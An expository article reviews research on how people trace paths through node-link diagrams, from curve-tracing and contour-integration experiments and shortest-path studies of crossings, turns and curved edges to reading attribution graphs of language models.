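# Tracing paths through node-link diagrams, from perception studies to language-model circuits

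## Node-link diagrams, paths and the graphs drawn of language models

A node-link diagram shows things as marks and the relations between them as lines. Family trees, underground maps and organisation charts are examples. Mathematicians call the underlying structure a graph. In *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, Ware, Purchase and colleagues write that the nodes typically represent entities and the links represent relationships between them.

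A single line in a node-link diagram is easy to read, but answering many questions means following several lines in a row. A passenger planning a trip with two changes, or a programmer checking what a change to one part of a program will affect, has to follow a line to its end, choose where to go next and remember the way so far. Researchers have run experiments on this task since the mid-1990s, mostly with small abstract graphs whose nodes have no meaning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published detailed studies based on attribution graphs, diagrams that people read to follow how a model got from a prompt to an answer. The earlier experiments measured how people trace paths, but applying their results to attribution graphs is an inference, because attribution graphs are larger and their nodes carry meanings that the reader must also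 judge.

### A graph with seven nodes

An example node-link diagram has seven dots, labelled A to G. A is at the left edge of the page and G is at the right edge, both at mid-height. Two rows of dots lie between them. The top row has B, E and F, from left to right. The bottom row has D directly below B, and C directly below E. Eight straight lines join the dots: A–B, A–D, B–C, B–E, D–E, E–F, C–G and F–G.

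The dots are nodes and the lines are edges. A path is a sequence of edges leading from one node to another, and each edge counts as one hop. The path A–B–C–G has three hops. Two other paths from A to G, A–B–E–F–G and A–D–E–F–G, have four, and any others have more, so A–B–C–G is the shortest path. "Shortest" refers to the number of hops, not the length of the lines on the page. Moving C down to the bottom margin would stretch two of the three lines, but the path would still be the shortest.

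The edge that runs down from B to C crosses the edge that climbs from D to E. There is no node at the crossing, so a reader who switches from one edge to the other there has made a mistake. Crossings are a property of the drawing, not of the graph. If C moves up to the top row and E and F move down to the bottom row, the crossing disappears, although every edge still joins the same two nodes.

A branch edge leaves a node on the path but is not part of the path. For a reader following A–B–C–G, the branch edges are A–D, B–E and F–G, which leave the path at A, B and G. D–E is not a branch edge because it crosses the path without touching any of its nodes.

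Some graphs have directed edges, which have an arrowhead and allow travel only one way. If all eight edges point right, a reader can still take the same paths from A to G. If the edge between B and C points to B instead, the reader can no longer take the three-hop path, and the two four-hop paths tie for shortest.

### The shortest-path task

Experimenters usually test how well people understand a diagram with the shortest-path task, in which they mark two nodes and ask how long the shortest path between them is. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, Purchase asked 55 computer science students this question about ten drawings of one graph with 16 nodes and 28 edges. The students first learned what "node", "edge", "path" and "path length" mean and practised on six other drawings. The correct answers ranged from two to five, and a program recorded how long each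 student took and whether the answer was right. In two further questions, Purchase asked how many nodes, or how many edges, one would have to remove to disconnect the two marked nodes from each other.

Path finding has since become the most common way to test how well people read the connections in a node-link diagram. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) surveyed 152 experiments on these diagrams and found that 114 included tasks on topology, meaning how the nodes connect. Of these, 66 used path finding. Researchers still use it. For example, Mooney, Miller and colleagues chose a shortest-path task to test whether people work better with drawings of low "stress", a measure of how poorly distances on the page match distances in hops.

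The shortest-path task is appealing partly because its answer is one number, which a computer can work out beforehand, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is good enough. The task also makes it hard for readers to avoid following the edges. They may be able to guess which node has the most neighbours by glancing at the busiest part of a diagram, but to count hops they have to go from edge to edge, and a careful reader will also try rival paths before calling one the shortest. Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006) argued in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* that all complex graph tasks can be broken down into a series of simple ones. On that view, the shortest-path task combines finding a node's neighbours, moving to one of them, checking whether it is the target, and keeping count.

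Node-link diagrams are good for path finding. The main alternative is the adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever an edge joins two nodes. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which matrices worked better than node-link diagrams for many tasks on dense graphs, but not for path finding.

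Versions of the task differ, which matters when comparing results. *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* (2008) explains that experimenters usually highlight the two end nodes so that the time spent finding them isn't mixed up with the time spent tracing the path. It also included a version without highlighting, because two earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of crossings and only one of them had marked the nodes. The answers participants give also differ. In *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025), they reported the number of edges, while in the 2020 study they counted the nodes between the two ends. For A and G in the small graph above, the correct answers would be three edges and two nodes.

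Finding a path is also a different task from following one. Someone looking for the shortest path has to choose which edge to take at every node instead of just staying on a given path. In the 2018 survey, Yoghourdjian and colleagues classified shortest-path questions as topology tasks, and tasks that told participants which path to follow as browsing tasks.

A weakness of the score is that a reader can follow a wrong path and still give the correct answer. Suppose a reader of the seven-node graph goes from A to D, starts along the edge towards E, slips at the crossing onto the line to C, and continues to G. The path A–D–C–G does not exist, but the reader would count three hops, which is the correct answer. The 2020 experiment let participants answer "unsure" so that they did not have to guess, but a reader who slips without noticing would have no reason to choose that option.

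Graph size also limits the evidence. Three quarters of the experiments in the survey used graphs of at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and the survey describes node-link diagrams as reasonable for path finding below 200 nodes. The later experiment, by some of the same researchers, suggests a lower limit. Its 22 participants worked with 42 computer-generated graphs of 25 to 175 nodes. They failed to give the correct answer in more than half of the trials on graphs with 50 or more nodes and six edges per node, and on graphs with more than 100 nodes and two edges per node. A useful limit therefore has to account for edges as well as nodes. Most of what researchers know about path tracing comes from diagrams well within the range that people can manage.

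### Tokens, features, logits and attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A language model takes in a prompt as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. To choose the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The model computes the logits from the prompt's tokens through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers search these layers for features, which are directions or units that they interpret as representing a concept. One feature may be active when the text relates to Texas, and another when the model is about to name a capital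 city. Researchers label a feature by looking at examples of text that activate it, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

An attribution graph is a directed graph that estimates how input tokens and features contributed to a model's output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs with their logits, and error nodes for what the method leaves unexplained. An edge gives the estimated direct effect of one node on another. The full graph is too large to view, so researchers prune it by removing the nodes and edges with the least estimated influence. They also often group features with similar roles into a supernode, drawn as one node. In the simplified diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

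In research on language models, "hop" can also mean a step of reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop identifies the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second recalls his mother. A single step of reasoning can correspond to more than one edge in a diagram. In the Dallas diagram, the "capital" supernode promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". These two edges belong to one inference, that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the sections that follow, a hop is always one edge of a drawn path.

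### Three things a reader can get wrong

A reader of the Dallas diagram has to see which nodes the lines join, decide which path matters, and work out what the whole chain means. A mistake at any step spoils the steps after it. The sections below cover these steps in order.

Mistakes about which nodes a line joins are visual errors. If the line from "capital" crosses the line from "Dallas", a reader who switches lines at the crossing will think that "capital" leads to "Texas". The experiments on small graphs are most relevant to these mistakes, because readers follow a line in much the same way whatever the nodes represent.

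A reader can also trace every line correctly and still choose the wrong path. In the shortest-path task, the right path is the one with the fewest hops, but attribution graphs have no such rule. Ameisen and colleagues drew one for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their model completes with "basketball". One path runs from the name through features related to basketball, and another runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general. The "Michael Jordan" features also have a direct edge to the output. This one-hop path would be the correct answer in an experiment like Purchase's, but it skips the intermediate features that the researchers hoped to find. The Dallas prompt raises a similar difficulty, since Lindsey and colleagues report a "shortcut" alongside the route through Texas.

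A reader can trace a path correctly and still misunderstand what it means. Purchase distinguished relational reading, which concerns only the structure of the graph, from interpretive reading, which uses the diagram to answer a question about its subject, such as which parts of a program a change would affect. Her experiment tested relational reading and left interpretive reading for later work. A person who has correctly followed "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" still has to ask whether "Texas" is a fair label for the features grouped under it, and whether the model computes its answer this way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal the steps" behind an output, and Lindsey and colleagues treat theirs as hypotheses, which they test by suppressing features in the model and observing what changes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and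 colleagues, 2026) lists questions that shortest-path tasks do not test and that remain even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, the part of the model's computation that matters for a given output: what role each node plays, whether the steps amount to a procedure that a person could understand, and whether the same account holds for other outputs.

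## How attention follows a single line

Following one edge from a node to the next is the smallest step in reading a node-link diagram. Psychologists call this curve tracing. Experiments since the 1980s show that it takes measurable time, although it usually feels instantaneous, and that the time depends on how long the line is, how much it bends and how close other lines are. The reader's attention starts at a known point, such as a node the reader has just found, and spreads along the line until it reaches a second point or the line ends. The eyes can stay still while this happens.

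### Two marks on one curve or on two

Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay introduced the standard test in 1986. Each display showed two small Xs and two winding curves that did not cross. One X lay on a curve at the centre of the display, where the participant was already looking. The other lay either further along the same curve or on the second curve, and the participant had to decide which as quickly as possible.

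*Visual Cognition and Visual Routines* (Ullman, 1996) says that the two Xs were always 1.8 degrees of visual angle apart in a straight line. Visual angle measures how much of the field of view something takes up. For example, a drawing 65 millimetres wide, seen from 93 centimetres, spans about 4 degrees. The distance between the Xs along the curve varied in steps of 2.2 degrees, and *Cognitive programs* (Tsotsos and Kruijne, 2014) gives the range as 2.2 to 8.8 degrees. The second X was therefore equally far from the centre of gaze on every trial, and only the length of curve between the two changed.

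People took longer to answer "same" when more of the curve lay between the Xs. The researchers concluded that people trace the curve from one X to the other, because that length should not have mattered if they had recognised the whole curve at once or judged by how close together the Xs looked. Eye movements can't explain the result, because the display could be as short as 250 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to follow the curve. Participants were also unaware of tracing. Ullman reports that most of them said they "simply" saw the Xs on one curve or on two, and in the easiest condition they answered in about 750 milliseconds.

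People also make more mistakes when they have to trace farther along a curve. *Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991) used two dots instead of the Xs. In the first experiment, 16 students saw each display for 200 milliseconds and another 16 saw it until they answered. When the dots were on the same curve, errors in the brief-display group rose from about 5 percent of trials at the shortest distance to about 20 percent at the longest. In the other group, they rose only from about 1 to 5 percent. Jolicoeur and Ingleton suggest that students who had only a glimpse were tracing a fading image, which became harder to use the longer they took. Someone reading a diagram can see the lines the whole time, so the lower figures are the better guide.

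### What makes tracing faster or slower

In experiments by Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay (1991), people traced curves at an average of about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, measured along the curve. At that rate, an edge 13 centimetres long on a screen 93 centimetres away would take about a fifth of a second to trace. Speeds varied widely, however. Ullman reports that people traced straight lines fastest and slowed steadily as curves bent more tightly.

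Nearby lines also slowed people down. Jolicoeur and Ingleton describe one of the 1991 experiments, in which equally spaced parallel lines covered the display and people judged whether two dots lay on the same line. Response times rose with the distance between the dots, and rose more steeply when the lines were closer together. Every line was straight, so curvature can't have caused the difference.

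When one curve was green and the other red, distance, curvature and nearby lines hardly mattered, because people could skip the tracing and check whether both Xs lay on the same colour. According to Ullman, they switched to this shortcut without planning to.

Jolicoeur and Ingleton tested whether the absolute length of a line matters by showing people the same pairs of curves at two sizes, one twice the other. The dots were 2, 4, 6 or 8 degrees apart along the small curves, and 4, 8, 12 or 16 degrees apart along the large ones. If people traced at a fixed speed, each added stretch of a large curve should have taken twice as long as the matching stretch of a small one. It took about the same time, which means they traced the large curves about twice as fast. The result held in a second experiment, where the size changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people didn't need to know the size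 in advance to adjust their speed.

This suggests that enlarging a whole diagram, or moving closer to it, won't make its lines quicker to follow. Doubling the drawing's size doubles the length of each line but also the gaps between lines, and the two changes cancel out. Moving lines further apart without lengthening them should help. But the experiments covered only a twofold change in size, and the smaller curves were still easy to see. Enlarging a diagram that is too small to read would still help.

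### Large steps in open space, small steps between close lines

These results led Jolicoeur and his colleagues to propose that people trace a line with a window of attention that changes size as it moves, which researchers call a zoom lens. The window should contain only one line, because if it contains two, attention may continue along the wrong one. It can be wide and move in long steps through open space, but has to be narrow and take short steps between close lines or around a tight bend.

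If the window moves one width at a time, a line 12 units long takes 6 steps with a window 2 units wide and 24 steps with a window half a unit wide. If the drawing doubles in size, the line becomes 24 units long and the 2-unit window can grow to 4 units, so tracing still takes 6 steps.

The zoom lens also explains why response times in the early results rose with distance, but not linearly. Jolicoeur and Ingleton describe follow-up experiments that paired each curve with a distractor curve, which either entered the first loop of the traced curve or stayed outside it. The rise was nearly linear only when the distractor was inside the loop, where it would keep the window narrow, as one would expect if people sped up through the open stretch when the distractor was outside.

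Jolicoeur and Ingleton acknowledged that their data did not rule out an alternative explanation, that people mentally enlarge a small drawing and then trace it at a fixed speed. They thought this unlikely because enlarging the drawing would only give people a longer curve to trace.

Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema (2014), in *A Growth-Cone Model for the Spread of Object-Based Attention during Contour Grouping*, modelled how attention spreads along a line in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Each neuron there responds to one patch of the field of view, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are small in the primary visual cortex, or V1, and larger in the areas that process the signal later. According to Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, the growth-cone model has attention advancing fastest in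 the area whose receptive fields cover the traced line and almost touch the neighbouring one. Where two lines run close together, only neurons with small receptive fields can separate them, and the connections between those neurons span short distances. Where the lines are far apart, neurons with larger receptive fields can take over, and each step covers more of the line.

*Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, 2016) tested the growth-cone model on solid shapes. In one experiment, 30 people looked at a fixed point on one of two adjacent wedges and judged whether a dot lay on the same wedge. A model based only on the distance from the fixed point to the dot explained 49 percent of the variation in response times. The growth-cone model explained 72 percent, because it also predicted that people would be slower near the edges,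 where only a small receptive field fits. Each added step took about 22 milliseconds. If steps along a line take as long, tracing the 6-step line in the example above would take about 0.13 seconds and the 24-step line about 0.53 seconds.

The model explained response times better than its rivals for plain outlines of animals and vehicles, but not for cartoons with inner lines or for colour pictures. Jeurissen and colleagues had estimated the step sizes from the outlines alone, and they suggest that inner lines, colours and textures also affected how quickly people responded. Reading times for a diagram with shaded groups and coloured nodes may be similarly hard to predict from the gaps between its lines.

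### Neural activity along the traced curve

Recordings from monkeys show a process in the brain that matches these response times. The monkeys look at a fixed point where one curve starts, while a second curve runs nearby. They have to move their eyes to the circle at the far end of the connected curve. At first, neurons in V1 respond similarly to both curves. After a delay, neurons whose receptive fields lie on the connected curve fire more strongly, and Mollard and colleagues note that this extra firing starts later in neurons with receptive fields further along the curve. According to *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*, the extra firing spreads at a speed comparable to human tracing.

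Another experiment tested the effect of nearby lines. The researchers drew the two curves close together at one place and varied the width of the gap. When they narrowed it, the extra firing started later, but only on the part of the curve beyond this bottleneck. This is strong evidence for the growth-cone model, because a general increase in difficulty would have delayed the extra firing along the whole curve.

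The extra firing also reflects which curve the monkey takes to be connected. *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* explains that when a monkey chooses the wrong curve, the extra firing appears on the curve it chose.

There is much less evidence from human neurons. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* reports recordings from areas V2 and V3, which lie next to V1, while a patient mentally traced a curve to a red circle. Neurons there also responded more strongly to the traced curve. According to Schmid and Neumann (2025), in *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing*, the neural recordings all come from monkeys and other non-human primates, except for those from one human patient with epilepsy. The comparison between people and monkeys relies mainly on people's response times.

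Researchers also disagree about whether attention stays on the part of a line it has already traced. In the zoom-lens model, attention moves on and leaves that part behind, whereas in the growth-cone model it spreads along the line and continues to cover it. In the monkey recordings, the extra firing lasted until it covered the whole curve, which favours spreading. Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood, in *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, found evidence that attention moves. They asked people to trace one of two intertwined lines and sometimes changed part of the display as they traced. People failed to notice changes near the start of the line when attention had had time to move away.

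These findings may be compatible, because a neuron can keep responding more strongly to one part of the line even when the person can't notice a change there. If attention covers the whole line, someone reading a diagram may still see where the line began when they reach the far end. If attention moves along the line instead, they have to remember the starting point or look back.

### Why aligned pieces look like one line

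Before following a line, a reader has to see that its short stretches belong together. Each neuron in V1 responds to only a small part of the line, and other lines may cross it. The principle of good continuation, which Gestalt psychologists described in the first half of the twentieth century, helps explain how people join the pieces. People tend to see pieces that line up smoothly as parts of the same line.

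In 1993, Field, Hayes and Hess tested whether people could see a path that had no drawn line. They filled displays with small striped patches pointing in random directions. In some displays, they placed a few patches along an invisible path and turned each one to point along it. People could see the aligned patches as a line winding through the rest, even though there were gaps between them and no single patch stood out. The path was harder to see when it turned sharply from one patch to the next, or when its patches did not point along it.

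In later experiments of this kind, called contour-integration experiments, researchers studied how quickly people join the pieces and which shapes they join most easily. Hess, Beaudot and Mullen (2001) found that people could still see a path when its patches flickered 10 to 30 times a second. When the alignment came and went, people could keep up with only 1 to 12 changes a second, and they linked straight paths faster than curved ones. Baker, Garrigan and Kellman (2020) found that people detect a path more easily when its curvature is constant. A smooth arc should therefore be easier to see as one edge than a wavy line between the same two nodes.

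Good continuation explains why people can usually follow a line through a crossing. In the seven-node graph, B–C and D–E both run straight through their crossing, so a reader who takes the smoothest continuation stays on the right edge. At a node, the smoothest continuation may be the wrong edge (the next section covers how bends at nodes affect readers). Good continuation also can't help when visual crowding (explained in a later section) stops the reader from telling neighbouring lines apart.

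To tell whether two distant points lie on the same line, a reader must do more than join neighbouring pieces. Schmid and Neumann distinguish an automatic process, which groups matching pieces across the whole display at once, from the slower, step-by-step grouping that people use in curve tracing. The automatic process supplies the stretches of line, and attention then spreads from one stretch to the next.

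### Computer models from 2025 and 2026

Two recent models describe how neurons could spread attention this way. In the model by Schmid and Neumann, a neuron fires more only when three signals coincide. The first indicates that there is a line in the neuron's receptive field, the second that the surrounding pieces fit with that line, and the third that the location matters for the task. The third signal comes from the part of the model that represents the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. This signal begins at the starting point and extends along the line as attention spreads.

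With one set of parameters, simulations reproduced both the delay further along a curve and the slower spread near distractors. The model shows that such a circuit could produce these effects, but not that the brain uses it. Schmid and Neumann call the thalamus "a likely candidate" and offer predictions for experimenters to test.

Mollard and colleagues asked how a network could learn to trace. Designers had set the connections of an earlier network, based on the growth-cone model, by hand. The new network learned to spread activity by trial and error, and was rewarded when it picked the dot connected to the starting point. It has receptive fields of four sizes, each three times as wide as the one before. Activity can spread at a given size only where the pieces of line inside the receptive field are connected and aligned. Elsewhere, the network must use a smaller size. After training on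 short curves, it could also trace longer curves and fill in solid shapes. It also predicted human response times and the spread of neural firing in monkeys.

This suggests that tracing a long line doesn't require experience with lines of that length, since the same local step can be repeated as needed. However, the researchers separately trained the part of the network that chooses the step size and gave it the correct answers, so the network doesn't show that rewards alone could teach the brain when to take large or small steps.

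### From one curve to a diagram with branches

Most of these experiments used a line with no branches. Tsotsos and Kruijne point out that the curves in the 1986 task were simple and had no crossing points. Once a participant had found the starting point, they had only one path to follow and only had to judge whether it led to the second mark. The results therefore apply most directly to tracing a single edge of a node-link diagram.

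At a node, several edges may be equally well connected to the point that attention has reached. A reader of the seven-node graph who arrives at B from A can continue to C or to E. Both edges are connected to B and eventually lead to G, so the reader cannot use connectedness to choose between them. If attention spread along every connected edge, it would reach all seven nodes, and the reader would learn that A and G are connected but not which path between them is shortest.

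Some questions only require knowing whether two points are connected. In Ullman's example, people have to see whether any line joins the centre of a figure to the surrounding circle. He suggests that they could activate several lines at once and check whether the activity reaches the circle. He also expected tracing to work at intersections and branching points, but the experiments he reviewed did not test this. *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* notes that researchers have since recorded from V1 while monkeys combined information from several branch points to reach a decision. Those monkeys could use cues in the display to identify the correct branch, but a reader looking for the shortest path usually has no such cues.

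## How path length, continuity, crossings and branches slow a reader

Tracing one edge takes a fraction of a second, but finding a path of four edges can take several seconds, depending partly on the layout. In 2002, Ware and colleagues estimated how many seconds four features of a path add: the number of hops, how much the path turns, the edges that cross it and the edges that branch off it. Later experiments support parts of their estimate, but these times change with the size of the graph and the shape of its edges.

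### What each feature costs

Forty-three students had to find the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of 42 nodes. Each pair had only one shortest path, which was three, four or five hops long. The graphs were drawn with a spring layout, which treats nodes as objects that push each other apart and edges as springs that pull joined nodes together. The students answered correctly 93 percent of the time.

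Ware and colleagues measured continuity by adding up the angles by which the path turns at its nodes, so a straight path scores zero. If one edge climbs to a node at 45 degrees and the next runs level from it, the path turns 45 degrees there. Good continuation, which helps a reader follow an edge through a crossing, should also help them follow the path from one edge to the next when it hardly turns.

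They then used regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. The analysis covered 137 drawings and gave this equation for response time:

seconds = −4.970 + (1.390 × hops) + (0.01699 × degrees of turning) + (0.654 × crossings on the path) + (0.295 × branches)

Each weight is the time that one more unit of a feature adds if the other three features stay the same. A crossing adds about two thirds of a second, and a right-angled turn adds about 1.5 seconds. The features rarely change one at a time. An extra hop also adds a node, where the path can turn and more edges can branch off, so lengthening a path usually adds more than the 1.4 seconds for the hop itself.

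The table compares two paths, each with four hops and five branches. One turns by 100 degrees in total and has two crossings, while the other turns by 20 degrees and has none.

| Feature | Weight (seconds) | Bent, crossed path | Straighter, uncrossed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.970 | −4.970 | −4.970 |
| Hops | 1.390 each | 4 hops: 5.560 | 4 hops: 5.560 |
| Turning | 0.01699 per degree | 100 degrees: 1.699 | 20 degrees: 0.340 |
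| Crossings | 0.654 each | 2 crossings: 1.308 | No crossings: 0 |
| Branches | 0.295 each | 5 branches: 1.475 | 5 branches: 1.475 |
| Predicted time | | 5.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Readers follow either path to answer the same question, and both paths have the same number of hops, but the equation predicts that readers will take about twice as long on the first. Someone laying out a diagram usually can't change the number of hops but can reduce turning and crossings, which here account for the entire 2.7-second difference in almost equal parts.

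Tracing the lines can account for only a small part of these times. At the average speed given in the previous section, a 13-centimetre edge takes about a fifth of a second to trace, which is a seventh of the time each hop adds. Readers presumably spend the rest choosing edges, counting and checking other paths. Branches probably add time because readers look along some of them before rejecting them (a later section describes which ones they try).

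### Does continuity matter more than crossings?

Path length alone explained 54.2 percent of the variance in response time between drawings. Adding continuity raised the figure to 64.2 percent, then adding crossings raised it to 76.0 percent and adding branches to 78.4 percent, leaving about a fifth unexplained.

Ware and colleagues concluded that continuity and crossings matter most after path length, and that earlier work on graph drawing had neglected continuity. Yoghourdjian and colleagues later summarised the finding as path length first and straightness second. That ranking follows the order in which the features entered the equation, but crossings added slightly more than continuity (11.8 percentage points against 10.0). Neither the order nor the amounts settle which matters more, because when two features tend to occur together, some of their shared contribution can be attributed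 to the one entered first.

The weights don't show which feature causes more delay overall either, since that depends on how much turning and how many crossings a diagram contains. They can still help in choosing between two layouts. Dividing 0.654 by 0.01699 gives 38.5, so one crossing slows a reader about as much as 38 degrees of turning. Adding one crossing to straighten a path by 60 degrees should therefore save time, but adding one to straighten it by 20 degrees should not.

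In one drawing from the 2020 experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, for example, the six shortest paths turned by about 106 degrees on average and had about 8.3 crossings each. At the 2002 rates, turning would add 1.8 seconds to the time needed to trace such a path, and crossings would add 5.4 seconds. Crossings would therefore be the main problem in a diagram this tangled, but sharp turns would matter more in a sparse diagram with hardly any crossings.

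The equation also treats all crossings alike, although the angle at which two edges cross affects how much the crossing hinders a reader, as a later section explains.

### Where the equation stops working

Because its constant is −4.970, the equation predicts a time of about minus five seconds for a path with no hops, turns, crossings or branches. Nobody would use the equation for such a path, but it also predicts −0.2 seconds for a straight, uncrossed path with three hops and two branches, and the students did see paths of that length.

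A possible reason is that each further hop takes longer than the one before. A reader who has found a five-hop path has more rival paths to rule out than one who has found a three-hop path. If time rises more steeply as paths get longer, a straight line fitted between three and five hops will fall below zero when extended to shorter paths and predict times that are too short for longer ones. The data can't confirm this, because no path had more than five hops. Multiplying 1.390 by ten is therefore a poor guide to how long a reader needs for ten hops.

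The experiment also kept graph size fixed. Yoghourdjian and colleagues varied it, using drawings with 50 to 1,050 edges. They combined each drawing's response times, errors and difficulty ratings into a single hardness score and looked for features that predicted it. Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and total number of crossings, generally mattered more than the length or straightness of the shortest path.

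The two results are less contradictory than they look. Every graph in the 2002 study had 42 nodes, so size couldn't explain any differences in the results. In the 2020 study, the largest graph had 21 times as many edges as the smallest, so size was almost certain to matter. Most of the 2020 drawings also had several shortest paths, so a bend in one mattered less if the reader could take another. The experimenters chose end nodes on opposite sides of the drawing, which often forced readers to search through its crowded middle. Yoghourdjian and colleagues caution that they had not designed the drawings to compare these features. Many of the features also increased together, although the researchers discarded statistical models whose predictors were too strongly correlated.

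The 2002 weights probably describe differences between paths in a moderately small graph. In a large, dense graph, the time a reader takes depends more on how much of the diagram they have to search than on the path they eventually find.

Purchase (2014) observed in *A healthy critical attitude* that researchers seldom repeat graph-drawing experiments but go on citing their conclusions as fact. Purchase, who had worked on the 2002 study, repeated one of her own experiments twice with small changes. That experiment examined how people sketch graphs, not how they trace paths. The main results held up, but she found that some of the original conclusions had been speculative and that the design had introduced bias.

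Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* that experiments measuring only time and accuracy don't show why one drawing works better than another, which makes it hard to tell where else the result will apply. They cite an experiment in which people looking for cliques, groups of nodes that are all joined to one another, were slower and less accurate with the layout that had fewer crossings. Bae and colleagues suggest that the other layout gathered the nodes into clusters that people could recognise. So a feature that makes it harder to find paths need not make other uses of the same diagram harder.

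### Curved edges

The 2002 measure of continuity counts only the turns at nodes, which is enough when every edge is straight but leaves out the turns a curved edge makes between its nodes. Designers sometimes choose curves because they can make the edges around a node easier to tell apart, or because people are thought to find them attractive. In 2012, two groups tested whether curves help people read a graph.

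In *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization*, Xu, Rooney and colleagues asked 28 people whether a two-hop path joined two highlighted nodes. The graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes. Each graph appeared with straight, slightly curved and heavily curved edges, while the nodes stayed in the same places.

People took 5.2 seconds on average with straight edges, 6.4 seconds with slight curves and 7.3 seconds with heavy curves. Accuracy was similar with straight edges (84.5 percent) and slight curves (82.4 percent), but fell to 67.5 percent with heavy curves, which is poor given that guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time.

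Crossings can't explain why heavy curves did worse than slight ones, because the number of crossings did not differ significantly between the two. Xu and colleagues concluded that the path's length on the page and its smoothness matter more. They inferred this by elimination, since they didn't vary length and smoothness separately. Their construction of the curves implies that a slightly curved edge leaves its node at 45 degrees to the straight line and a heavily curved one at 60 degrees. The heavy curves were also about 38 percent longer than straight edges, against about 7 percent for the slight ones. So part of the harm may have come from the length and bend of each edge rather than from sharper turns at the nodes. That would fit the finding that people trace a line more slowly when it bends more tightly.

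In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues included Lombardi drawings, which use circular arcs to spread the edges evenly around each node. The 65 participants each saw one kind of edge and did four tasks on graphs of 50, 100 and 200 nodes. Averaged over the four tasks, they took 9.2 seconds with straight edges, 8.7 seconds with Lombardi drawings and 12.8 seconds with slight curves.

We can learn little about paths from these averages. When Xu and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, the kind of edge significantly affected time only when people counted the neighbours that two nodes shared. It also affected accuracy in the two-hop task, where people got 7.2 of 8 answers right with slight curves, 6.9 with straight edges and 6.4 with Lombardi drawings. In the first experiment, however, people were no more accurate with slight curves than with straight edges. Different people saw each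 kind of edge, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

In *On The Usability of Lombardi Graph Drawings*, Purchase, Hamer and colleagues had the same 69 people work with every layout, which removes that problem. The graphs had 20 or 40 nodes and either 1.25 or 3.5 edges per node. One layout was an ordinary spring layout with straight edges. Another kept the nodes in the same positions but drew the edges as arcs, and another used arcs and also moved the nodes.

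On the shortest-path task, people took 11.9 seconds with straight edges and 14.8 seconds when arcs replaced them. Only the edges had changed, so this is good evidence that the arcs slowed people down, by about a quarter. Errors rose from 8.2 to 12.1 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the layout also moved the nodes, people took 13.5 seconds and made errors in 23.9 percent of trials, significantly more than with straight edges.

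Purchase and colleagues had expected the wider angles and smoother look of Lombardi drawings to help. One reason they may not help with paths is that spacing edges evenly around a node doesn't make the paths through it straight. When three edges leave a node at equal angles, they are 120 degrees apart, so every path through the node turns by 60 degrees. Wide angles do make edges easier to tell apart, and the layout that moved the nodes produced the fewest errors when people judged which node had the most edges.

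Participants in this experiment preferred the arcs with unmoved nodes, but their preferences barely correlated with their times or errors. In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 50 of the 65 participants preferred straight edges.

The times also show why the 2002 equation shouldn't be used to predict how long people will take on other graphs. Even with straight edges, people took more than twice the 5.1 seconds the equation predicts for the bent path in the worked example. Half of the graphs Purchase and colleagues used were dense, with up to 140 edges, which may account for much of the gap.

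### Stress

The features discussed so far are visible on the page, but stress depends on the whole graph. Stress is the mismatch between how far apart nodes are on the page and the number of hops between them. Many layout programs try to minimise it.

Mooney, Purchase and colleagues (2024) needed a measure that would not change when a drawing was enlarged, and chose one devised by the statistician Joseph Kruskal:

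stress = √[ Σ(distance on the page − fitted distance)² ÷ Σ(distance on the page)² ]

The sums run over every pair of nodes. To find the fitted distances, a program plots each pair's distance on the page against its distance in hops and draws the closest line that never falls as the number of hops rises. If page distances already rise with hops, the line fits them exactly and stress is zero. Enlarging the drawing multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so stress doesn't change. The researchers subtracted stress from 1 so that a higher score is better.

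They generated random graphs of 10, 25 and 50 nodes and made 405 drawings of them, using a program that moved the nodes until each drawing reached a chosen score between 0.4 and 0.8. Novices who had learned what stress means could often tell which of two drawings had less of it.

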